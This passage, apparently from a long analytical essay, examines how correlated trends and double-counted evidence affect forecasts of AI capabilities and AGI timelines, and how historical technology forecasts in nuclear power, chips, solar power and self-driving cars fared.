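Suppose, for simplicity, that an index is the plain average of ten benchmarks, and an analyst averages it with the scores on three of those ten. Each of the three then gets 27.5 per cent of the weight instead of an equal 10 per cent, and each of the other seven gets 2.5 per cent. The analyst has counted the three benchmarks twice, the same mistake Enke and Zimmermann's subjects made with computer A. If the analyst picked the three because they had risen the most, the result will also be too optimistic.

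The time horizon is not independent of the index either. Epoch AI includes METR's horizons in its benchmark comparison and describes the benchmarks in that comparison as inputs to the index. Some analysts also convert index scores into estimated time horizons for models that METR has not tested. Agreement between those estimates and the index is not independent confirmation, because the estimates are derived from the index.

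Outsiders sometimes can't tell how much two figures overlap. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress on AECI, the company's benchmark measure, had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. News reports also carried a broader conclusion from the same study, that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The two figures seem to support each other, but readers can't judge how far the second depends on the first because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

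### Measures that can disagree with benchmarks

A measure adds more information if it could lag while benchmark scores rise. One such measure is whether a software project's maintainers would accept code written by AI. Most coding benchmarks run automatic tests, which code can pass even if it is badly documented, hard to maintain or inconsistent with the rest of the project. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program graded it.

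Field trials measure whether AI helps people get work done. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the result is a poor guide to today's models, but it remains a clear case of AI slowing people's work while benchmark scores were rising quickly.

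AI companies have begun to publish similar figures about their own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI, working without human help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 per cent of the time at complex coding for inference (running finished models). A 50 per cent horizon on this work would be at most a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

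Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. He finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing. His benchmark estimates are converted from index scores into time horizons, which adds error. Some real requests may also be impossible, and the 80 per cent measure is very sensitive to these. If 15 per cent were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. If more than 20 per cent were impossible, no model could reach 80 per cent at any task length. Naam's ratios are therefore probably too high as measures of ability, but impossible requests alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

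Part of the gap comes from what METR chose to measure. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so they resemble a new contractor's work more than that of an employee who knows the project. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. A METR researcher reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

Even the internal figures measure only parts of the research process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that its researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents harder tasks. It added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

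Open-ended tasks may be the best test of whether progress is general, because developers can't easily train for work that no program can grade. In one such task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap but not yet a trend. Models once scored close to zero on many benchmarks that they have since nearly completed. If a single underlying ability drives the scores, performance on open-ended tasks should rise along with time horizons over the next few rounds of testing, but if developers are improving each skill separately, it should lag until they find a way to train for judgement.

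## AI timeline forecasts that combine several trends

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work, often called AI timelines, draw on benchmarks and time horizons as well as trends in spending, chips and software. Their usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but roughly it means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare the main forecasting methods for the RAND Corporation. They find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates, and conclude that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". Their review includes these central dates:

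| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | 2020 | AGI by the platform's own criteria | about 2070 |
| Metaculus | early 2026 | The same | about 2033 |
| Ajeya Cotra's compute model | 2020 | AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's | about 2050 |
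| Compute models with newer data | 2025 | Varies | about 2030 |

There is a reasonable case for RAND's conclusion because the methods have different weaknesses. Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023, researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years after their date for machines that outperform people at every task. Prediction markets need narrow questions that someone can settle, which probably makes their dates too early. Compute models depend on quantities such as the brain's computing power, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Neither survey wording nor a bad estimate of the brain's computing power could have shifted all three forecasts, so their agreement is good evidence that informed opinion has shifted. It is much weaker evidence that the new dates are right, because the people behind all three methods learn about AI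 from the same sources.

### What the methods have in common

Market forecasts often jump to earlier dates after a major model release, and surveys reflect researchers' reactions to the same releases. Survey respondents, traders and modellers can also all consult Epoch AI's figures on compute and METR's time horizons. If those trends are a poor guide to the future, they will mislead all three groups together.

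The forecasters also rely on one another. Cotra, who built the best-known compute model, now works at METR, which produces the time horizons that other modellers extrapolate. She and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads another forecasting group, gave feedback on the RAND review. Sarma and colleagues also cite "an independent European policy assessment" that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They say it reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published it too, so it adds little further confirmation.

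The review later warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". Nobody can measure that correlation yet, because AGI has not arrived and there is no outcome to compare the forecasts with. If it were 0.7, the three methods would be equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7), or 1.25, independent ones.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra published her model in 2020 while working for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, or "anchors". She then projected three trends and multiplied them:

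effective compute = spending on a training run × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

As methods improve, a developer needs less compute to get the same result, and algorithmic efficiency measures that reduction. For each year, Cotra compared the effective compute a developer could afford with her probability distribution for the amount needed to train such a system. The share of the distribution below the affordable amount gave the chance that training would be possible by that year.

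Most of the spread in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI came from her estimate of the computation needed to train such a system, which ranged over many powers of ten. She used a single best-guess path for each of three trends (the price of computation, algorithmic efficiency and spending on training) and tried faster and slower versions separately. Her main probability curve therefore made little allowance for all three trends being wrong in the same direction.

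Compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew faster than Ajeya Cotra had assumed, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Higher spending probably contributed to both errors, since it bought more chips and paid for more research into better methods. Tom Davidson extended her approach to include AI speeding up AI research, and his model also pointed to about 2040. With newer data, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

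### Aschenbrenner's sum

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler calculation in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured growth in powers of ten, so he could add the trends instead of multiplying them. Between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the end of 2027, he expected compute to grow by two to three powers of ten and algorithmic efficiency by one to three, for a total of three to six. His best guess was about five, which was comparable to the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so he expected a similar jump in ability.

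He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and more time to reason, but did not include them in the total. He concluded that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner's range adds the two low ends and the two high ends, which is correct if the errors are fully correlated. If they were independent, the range would be about 3.4 to 5.6. He therefore allowed for correlated errors in the two trends he measured, whether or not he meant to. The range doesn't account for uncertainty about how much ability a given amount of effective compute will produce, which is the least certain part of the argument.

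### The AI Futures model

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a new forecasting model that December. The model's first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. The group estimated how much effective compute an automated coder would take by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the length they thought it would need.

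The rest of the model is a loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding, which lets a company run more experiments, though the supply of chips limits how many. The model multiplies the rate of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting them, to get research effort. Research effort then raises software efficiency, S:

growth of S per year = S^(1 − β) × research effort

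The parameter β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Greater software efficiency raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The forecasters give a range for each uncertain parameter and run many simulations with different values. They also specify correlations between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste, so simulations that reach the automated coder early tend to show rapid progress afterwards. The loop creates further links, because slow software progress delays automation, which slows software progress again. The model treats dependence much more fully than Cotra's or Aschenbrenner's forecasts do, but its results still depend on which links the forecasters included.

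These forecasts also depend heavily on one parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less time than the one before. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that this factor could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

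The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. In a simplified example, AI needs 15 more doublings and the next one takes six months. If every doubling takes the same time, the total is 7.5 years. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the total is about 4 years, and if each takes 10 per cent more, it is about 16. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this percentage well from time horizons, because it is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean.

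Kwa's alternative to the AI Futures model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research and development is 2032. This gives the AI Futures forecast only limited support, because Kwa started from the AI Futures model and based his parameter values partly on other timeline models.

Kwa draws his uncertain parameters independently. He found that dates after 2036 required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. If each has a 20 per cent chance, both happen in 4 per cent of cases when they are independent, but in 20 per cent when they always occur together. Both might well reflect the same fact, such as a long tail of research problems that AI finds hard.

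Every run also uses the same growth path for compute and for staff. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress "hits a wall". He uses "wall" to mean slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, with no breakthroughs and no useful new ways to spend resources. The main risk to his forecast is that several trends fail together, which his simulations leave out.

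### Three methods inside one model

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had added two more ways to estimate what an automated coder requires. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes one based on AI companies' revenue and another based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo noticed that all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident.

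In the uplift method, which is the easiest to follow, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from a 1.2-fold speedup would take 33 months and starting from a fourfold speedup would take 13, a much narrower spread than the time-horizon method can produce.

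All three methods still feed into one model, which uses them only to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. The three resulting dates therefore share the model's assumptions about future chips, staff and software progress. The revenue method also depends on the forecast of AI capabilities, because it projects revenue from Epoch AI's capability index. If compute grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early. Their agreement supports the estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs, but not the forecast of how soon AI will reach that level.

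The inputs also overlap, since Kokotajlo supplied his own guesses for all three methods. He lengthened his estimate of the uplift doubling time partly because two researchers he respects thought it was longer. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

Kokotajlo also mentions a fourth method, which compares actual events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Events seemed to be moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and at 75 per cent the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But coding uplift was one of the measures in that comparison, so it counted twice.

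### Investment as a shared cause

AI companies use investors' money and their own revenue to buy chips for training models and running experiments, and to pay researchers and the specialists who produce training data. Compute, staff, experiments and data can therefore all grow quickly while funding is growing quickly, but their growth slows when funding growth slows.

Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a signal, since companies are backing their expectations with hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They recognise some circularity, because the biggest investors make some of the boldest forecasts, and they note that companies may spend simply because they fear losing to a rival. Yet in their summary of the evidence, they give compute trends, capital investment and the shift towards earlier forecast dates their highest robustness rating, and say the ratings account for independence.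 Capital investment buys the compute, and forecasters move their dates partly because compute is growing, so these are closer to three stages of one process than to three separate signals.

Some forecasts break compute growth itself into component trends. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* multiplies growth in the world's stock of AI chips, 2.25 times a year, by growth in the leading company's share of it, 1.5 times a year, to get about 3.4 times a year. A company's share of the world's chips, like Chauncey Starr's electricity share, cannot pass 100 per cent. The two trends could also be positively or negatively correlated. If investors abandoned the whole industry, the stock and the leader's share might both stop growing, but if they abandoned only the weaker companies, the leader's share could rise.

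*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, treats investment as part of a loop. Investment increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more work, and the resulting economic growth pays for more investment. As with solar panels, such a loop can keep linked trends going for a long time, but it also means that a slowdown in one trend slows the others.

Construction may slow the growth of AI compute even if investors stay enthusiastic. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it. If existing trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

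What would slower compute growth do to time horizons? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so that algorithmic progress depends on compute as well. From these assumptions, and the steady growth of both horizons and compute up to 2025, they derive a simple rule:

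growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute growth halves, time horizon growth also halves. A forecaster who treated compute and algorithms as independent, equally important trends would expect time horizon growth to fall by only a quarter.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

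One test of the theory compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with nearly constant methods. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers did not consider this result decisive. Their main calculation also excludes the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving software rapidly without more chips, which would weaken the link between compute and time horizons.

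The 2026 results suggest the constant in their rule has changed. Up to 2025, OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months means horizons grow tenfold a year, while Kwa assumes compute grows 2.6-fold. New training methods have probably added gains beyond those from compute. At the latest rate, AI's time horizon would grow from a working week to a working month by about the middle of 2027, two years before the date Whitfill and colleagues got by extrapolating the older trend. A compute slowdown could still delay later milestones, but the forecast dates for them now look too late.

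### The record so far

Most long-range forecasters in the table have had to move their dates forward. Shorter-range forecasts have missed too. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March after finding a bug. By November the best models were completing tasks that take a person about a working week, which is near the top of her range, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

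Cotra explained her mistake in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She had started from the 2019–2025 trend, which she remembered as two doublings a year, and raised the result slightly because recent growth looked faster. From a starting horizon of 5 hours, the trend since 2024 would have given about 43 hours, and the 2025 trend alone about 54. She concluded that she should have relied on the latest year instead of the previous seven. She then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's results in November were still well below that.

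Kokotajlo also expected a slowdown. In December 2025 he thought that the recent acceleration came mainly from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and that companies could not keep this up for long. Unlike Cotra's rule of thumb, this was a sensible argument about a cause, but it led to an error in the same direction. A forecaster who treated their forecasts as independent evidence would have been too confident that growth was about to slow.

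Kokotajlo's group has made errors in the opposite direction as well. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research and the limits that scarce compute puts on experiments, and it contained a programming bug. The group had also expected faster growth in compute and staff. Each correction moved the date later, so the errors had added up instead of cancelling. New evidence then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

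Expert panels still give much later dates for broader milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one such panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published that June, gives median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions.

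Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since automating one company's programming is much easier than outperforming top professionals in every office job. But Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo expected AGI itself around 2030, so some real disagreement remains. This is evidence that not everyone who has studied the question shares the view on which the timeline modellers agree.

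But the panels may have shared habits of their own. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found in 95 predictions about AI that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. The panel's medians of 21 and 24 years fit that pattern, as does the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. This is a reason not to treat the later dates as the safe choice, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

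### Wider ranges in both directions

Correlated evidence justifies wider ranges in both directions. It does not by itself justify later dates.

Suppose a milestone requires five more powers of ten of effective compute. Compute and algorithms are each expected to contribute half a power of ten a year, so the central forecast is five years. Suppose also that each rate could plausibly be 50 per cent higher or lower. If the errors are independent, the likely range is about 3.7 to 7.7 years. If they are fully correlated, it is 3.3 to 10 years. Correlation widens the range but leaves the central forecast unchanged. Both ranges extend further on the late side only because a drop in the growth rate adds more time than an equal rise saves.

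A forecaster needs a separate reason to move the central estimate. Epoch AI's lead times are a reason to move it later, and AI's growing role in AI research is a reason to move it earlier. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another member of the AI Futures Project, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030, the model's result, to mid-2032. His reasons included shortages of training data and the likelihood of undiscovered mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo pushed his dates back by a year, then separately widened his range at both ends. He gave about a 9 per cent chance to dramatic change by the end of 2026, and a 6 per cent chance that AGI would not exist in 2050.

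## What the cases share and where they differ

Five of the seven cases have outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The two AI cases are unresolved, although some of their short-range forecasts have already proved wrong.

| Case | Main indicators | Shared cause | Use in forecasts | What stopped or separated the trends | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Electricity demand, energy use, reactor orders and size | Economic growth and unchanged energy habits | Corroborating and component | Demand growth slowed after 1973; costs were already rising | Demand and capacity too high, costs too low |
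| Expert systems | Systems in use, start-ups, Lisp machine sales, public funding | Confidence in the technology and the money it attracted | Corroborating | Confidence ran out and cheaper computers caught up | Too high |
| Computer chips | Density, clock speed, voltage, cost | Shrinking transistors | Corroborating and component | Voltage stopped falling, so speed stalled while density kept rising | Speed too high, density roughly right |
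| Solar panels and batteries | Cost, installations, factories | A loop between cost and sales, with public support | Component | Nothing for decades; growth in yearly solar additions may now have stopped | Progress underestimated |
| Self-driving cars | Image recognition, sensor prices, test miles, takeover rates | A breakthrough in deep learning and the investment it attracted | Corroborating | Most trends continued but did not measure rare situations | Dates too early |
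| AI benchmarks and time horizons | Test scores, time horizons, combined indexes | Spending, a general ability, or both | Corroborating | Unresolved | Unresolved; recent time horizons exceeded most forecasts |
| AI timelines | Compute, algorithms, investment, surveys | Investment and common sources of information | Corroborating and component | Unresolved | Unresolved; most long-range dates have moved earlier |

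The cause that the indicators shared was physical for chips, economic for nuclear power, and mainly financial for expert systems and self-driving cars. For solar power, it was a feedback loop. Forecasts failed in expert systems, where the trends stopped at almost the same time, in chips, where they diverged, and in self-driving cars, where they mostly continued.

Forecasters mostly lacked a good estimate of how long the cause of a trend would last. The causes themselves were usually public. Dennard's team had published its scaling rule thirty years before clock speeds stalled, and Starr's charts plainly tied energy use to economic growth. Identifying the kind of cause would have been of limited help, because the same kind could last much longer in one case than in another. Investment drove the trends in both expert systems and self-driving cars, but it collapsed in the first and continued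 past the missed deadlines in the second.

### Famous failures and the wider record

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often linked trends fail. Most are well known because the forecasts missed badly, and people seldom write about linked trends that continued roughly as expected. The forum essay *Generalizing from One Trend*, which warns against relying on one trend or group of trends, has the same limitation. Its examples include Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass starvation and a 1999 book predicting that the Dow Jones share index would soon reach 36,000. A reader replied that in Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasts, simple trend projection had done better than pundits.

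Systematic reviews reduce this problem by scoring all the forecasts that meet fixed criteria, including forgotten ones. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked for what distinguishes accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. Mullins (2018), one of those colleagues, later applied the same scoring rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* to long-term forecasts on many subjects, from population to energy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, studied forecasts published in the 1990s, including some from a novel. Tsai and colleagues searched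 5,498 records for tests of trend extrapolation and kept 25 studies.

| Review | Sample | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Eight experts rated each on a five-point scale; success meant an average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event had to happen close to the forecast date, within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
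| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents, ten or more years ahead | The same, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technology forecasts, nearly all for 2020 | Ten experts judged how far each had come true, from 0 to 1 | Average of 0.76 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 25 studies of trend extrapolation | Each study measured errors on data it had held back | No common success rate |

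The scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 14 per cent and 0.76. For a 20-year forecast, Fye and colleagues allowed six years either side of the predicted date. Kott and Perconti accepted a forecast if the technology had appeared in any technologically developed country by 2020, even if only as a prototype that had passed its tests. They also excluded vague statements and did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, an omission they call a profound limitation.

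Most long-range forecasts miss under the stricter rules, so the famous failures are unusual mainly for their size and cost. In an older review, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true. Specialists in a field did no better than other people.

The reviews don't suggest that extrapolation is worse than the alternatives. In Mullins's sample, quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48 per cent of the time, formal models 38 per cent, and expert opinion 16 per cent, which is below the 21 per cent Mullins calculated for a random guess. But these differences partly reflect which reports were in the sample. Half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report, and without it the success rate for trend analysis drops to 37 per cent. Nearly all the expert forecasts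 came from a 1964 RAND study.

Forecasts about computing did best. Albright found that about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robots, but could not explain why from their data. Albright attributes computing's better record to sustained trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. Those trends were linked, and relying on them worked for more than thirty years.

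These three findings are less independent than they seem, because chips improved quickly throughout most of the years they cover. The scoring also favours fields that move fast, because most of the forecasts were that something would exist by a given year, and under Albright's or Kott and Perconti's rules such a forecast fails only if progress is too slow. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) argues that anyone who extrapolated from 1966 would have expected too much in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. So a list of hoped-for inventions would look most accurate in electronics even if its makers understood every field equally well.

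### Whether related forecasts failed together

None of the reviews measured the correlation between errors in related forecasts. Two of the four worst-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list were about human hibernation, one lasting hours or days and the other months or years. Albright counted them as two failures when calculating the success rate, although they probably failed for the same reason.

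Kott and Perconti reduced this kind of repetition by merging similar statements from different authors. But when they tested whether information technologies differed from physical ones, they still treated the remaining 81 statements as independent, though several were about laser weapons or electromagnetic guns. If the outcomes had an average correlation of only 0.05, the 81 statements would provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

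The reviews also overlap. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, so the book appears in two of the reviews. Tsai and colleagues kept Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which allowed for correlated errors between overlapping forecasts of the same technology.

Economists have gone further in scoring related forecasts together. *Evaluating Wall Street Journal Survey Forecasters* (2002) notes that forecasters usually check each variable separately, and instead assesses their forecasts of several variables jointly. In technology, the closest work that Tsai and colleagues found is a group of papers by Zhang and others on linked trends. One of these papers used Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists developed for predators and prey, to let progress in passenger aircraft and progress in engines depend on each other. Fitted to data from 1960 to 1998, the equations predicted later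 performance better than a simple exponential or an S-curve did. This suggests that modelling the link can help, although papers that propose a new method usually report that it beats the alternatives. The paper also doesn't show how often forecasts for aircraft and engines go wrong together.

### How confident the forecasters were

Kahn and Wiener were unusually clear about their confidence. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that they wrote they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts on their list, and takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. A separate list of "less likely" innovations supports this reading, because it allowed for chances of up to about 83 per cent.

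Correlation makes the result somewhat weaker evidence of overconfidence, since one mistaken assumption could have ruined many forecasts at once. If each forecast had a 90 per cent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of 3, and the actual 45 would be 15 standard deviations below the expected 90. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, the standard deviation would be about 10 and the shortfall 4.5 standard deviations. That is still far too large to attribute to chance, so if Muehlhauser's reading is right, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

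The documents from the older cases say much less about confidence:

- **Nuclear power.** The Atomic Energy Commission gave a range for capacity in 2000, so it admitted some doubt, but far too little. Craig and colleagues conclude that energy forecasters of the period systematically underestimated uncertainty.
- **Expert systems.** Feigenbaum called reasoning machines inevitable. DARPA's public statements are poor evidence of confidence, since its leaders doubted their own argument about Japan.
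- **Chips.** The industry roadmap gave one clock speed for each year, though its editors called the figures targets.
- **Solar power.** The International Energy Agency presented scenarios, which depend on policy, and did not claim to be predicting. Experts who did give ranges for energy costs often made them too narrow.
- **Self-driving cars.** Companies mostly announced dates without probabilities, and they had investors and customers to impress.

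AI forecasters have been much more explicit about their uncertainty. METR publishes margins of error for its time horizons, and Cotra and Kokotajlo have given probabilities for particular outcomes. Researchers will eventually be able to check whether events given a 20 per cent chance happened about 20 per cent of the time, which they can't do for the reactor or robotaxi forecasts.

### What double-counting explains

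Double-counting makes forecasters too confident, but it doesn't by itself explain why a forecast was too high or too low. To show that it caused a failure, a historian would need evidence that forecasters became more confident because several indicators agreed, and that they would otherwise have hedged or acted differently. There is some evidence that agreement made them more confident. Nuclear advocates cited the Ford Foundation's report as confirmation of their own cost estimates, and Kurzweil presented dozens of related curves in support of one law. There is little evidence that forecasters would have hedged or acted differently without that agreement.

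Some of the errors would have happened without double-counting. The roadmap's projected clock speeds were too high because they relied on voltages that chips never reached, and a forecaster with only that chart would have made the same mistake. Utilities underestimated reactor costs even though finished plants were costing more than the estimates. Someone who looked only at image recognition could still have expected driverless cars by 2020.

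Optimism can't explain why forecasters underestimated solar power, though it is a simpler explanation for the failed forecasts about nuclear power, expert systems and self-driving cars. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) describes a systematic tendency to underestimate the technologies most important for cutting emissions. Manufacturing forecasts have also been both too high and too low. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reports that factory integration technologies fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while the internet spread much faster than expected in the 1990s.

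Fye and colleagues, and later Mullins, found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. This even balance probably understates how optimistic the full set of forecasts was, because Mullins could measure timing only for events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Many of the others presumably described things that forecasters had expected too soon.

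Promotion explains part of the nuclear, expert-system and self-driving forecasts, since many of the people making them had something to sell. But energy forecasters with no reactors to sell also overestimated demand. Prior opinions also influenced which forecasts people trusted. Lovins came closer than almost anyone to predicting the country's total energy use in 2000. In a survey of nearly 200 energy experts that Craig and colleagues describe, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's study the lowest possible grade for quality, while those who favoured conservation and renewable energy gave it an A−.

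The political scientist William Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' tendency to keep relying on assumptions after events have made them outdated. Hans Landsberg, looking back after two decades on the 1963 Resources for the Future study he had led, wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing". Assumption drag describes more of the cases than optimism does, because an old assumption can be wrong in either direction. Dupree's energy forecast was still far too high after he revised it for the oil embargo. The 2005 chip roadmap still projected that clock speeds would grow by 17 per cent a year, although they had already stalled. Energy modellers kept assuming minimum prices for solar power after actual prices had repeatedly fallen below them. Cotra relied on a seven-year trend in time horizons when the latest year was a better guide.

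Elaborate methods don't remove this dependence on assumptions. Craig and colleagues recount how Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at an international research institute, reproduced the results of its multimillion-dollar energy study almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's main inputs. In *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) found a similar effect in German growth forecasts, where more than 75 per cent of the squared errors varied with errors in the assumptions. Correct assumptions would have reduced the typical error only from 1.52 to 1.13 per cent.

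Assumption drag fits expert systems and self-driving cars less well. Both fields were new, and their forecasters went wrong mainly by expecting early successes to carry over to much harder problems.

Bad luck is hard to rule out in any single case. The oil embargo was a surprise, though Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast was far off even with roughly the right energy prices. California's power cuts in 2000 and 2001 are a better example. The state's forecasts of peak demand had generally been within 5 per cent of the actual figure and tended to be too high. But almost nobody had expected a dry winter, growing demand in neighbouring states, many power station shutdowns and a badly designed market all at once. If some of these tend to occur together, the combination seems less unlucky, so what people call bad luck may partly be a correlation they overlooked.

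Outdated or untested assumptions therefore explain the size and direction of most of the errors better than double-counting does. The two problems are connected, because agreement among several charts probably made forecasters slower to doubt the assumption behind them all. However, the older documents rarely show this.

The clearest written evidence comes from AI forecasting, where RAND's reviewers and Kokotajlo both drew some confidence from agreement among overlapping methods, though nobody can yet tell whether that was a mistake.

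## How to forecast from trends that move together

A forecaster who suspects that several trends share a cause can work through seven steps:

1. Define the event and list the indicators.
2. Draw what causes what.
3. Group the indicators that share a cause, and count each group once.
4. Estimate how far the forecast errors go together, from past misses or from changes, never from levels.
5. Simulate the trends jointly.
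6. Add scenarios in which the shared cause weakens or strengthens.
7. Name in advance an observation that would separate the competing explanations.

Researchers have tested some of these steps, but not the whole sequence. The example below uses the sequence to forecast when AI agents will complete month-long software projects.

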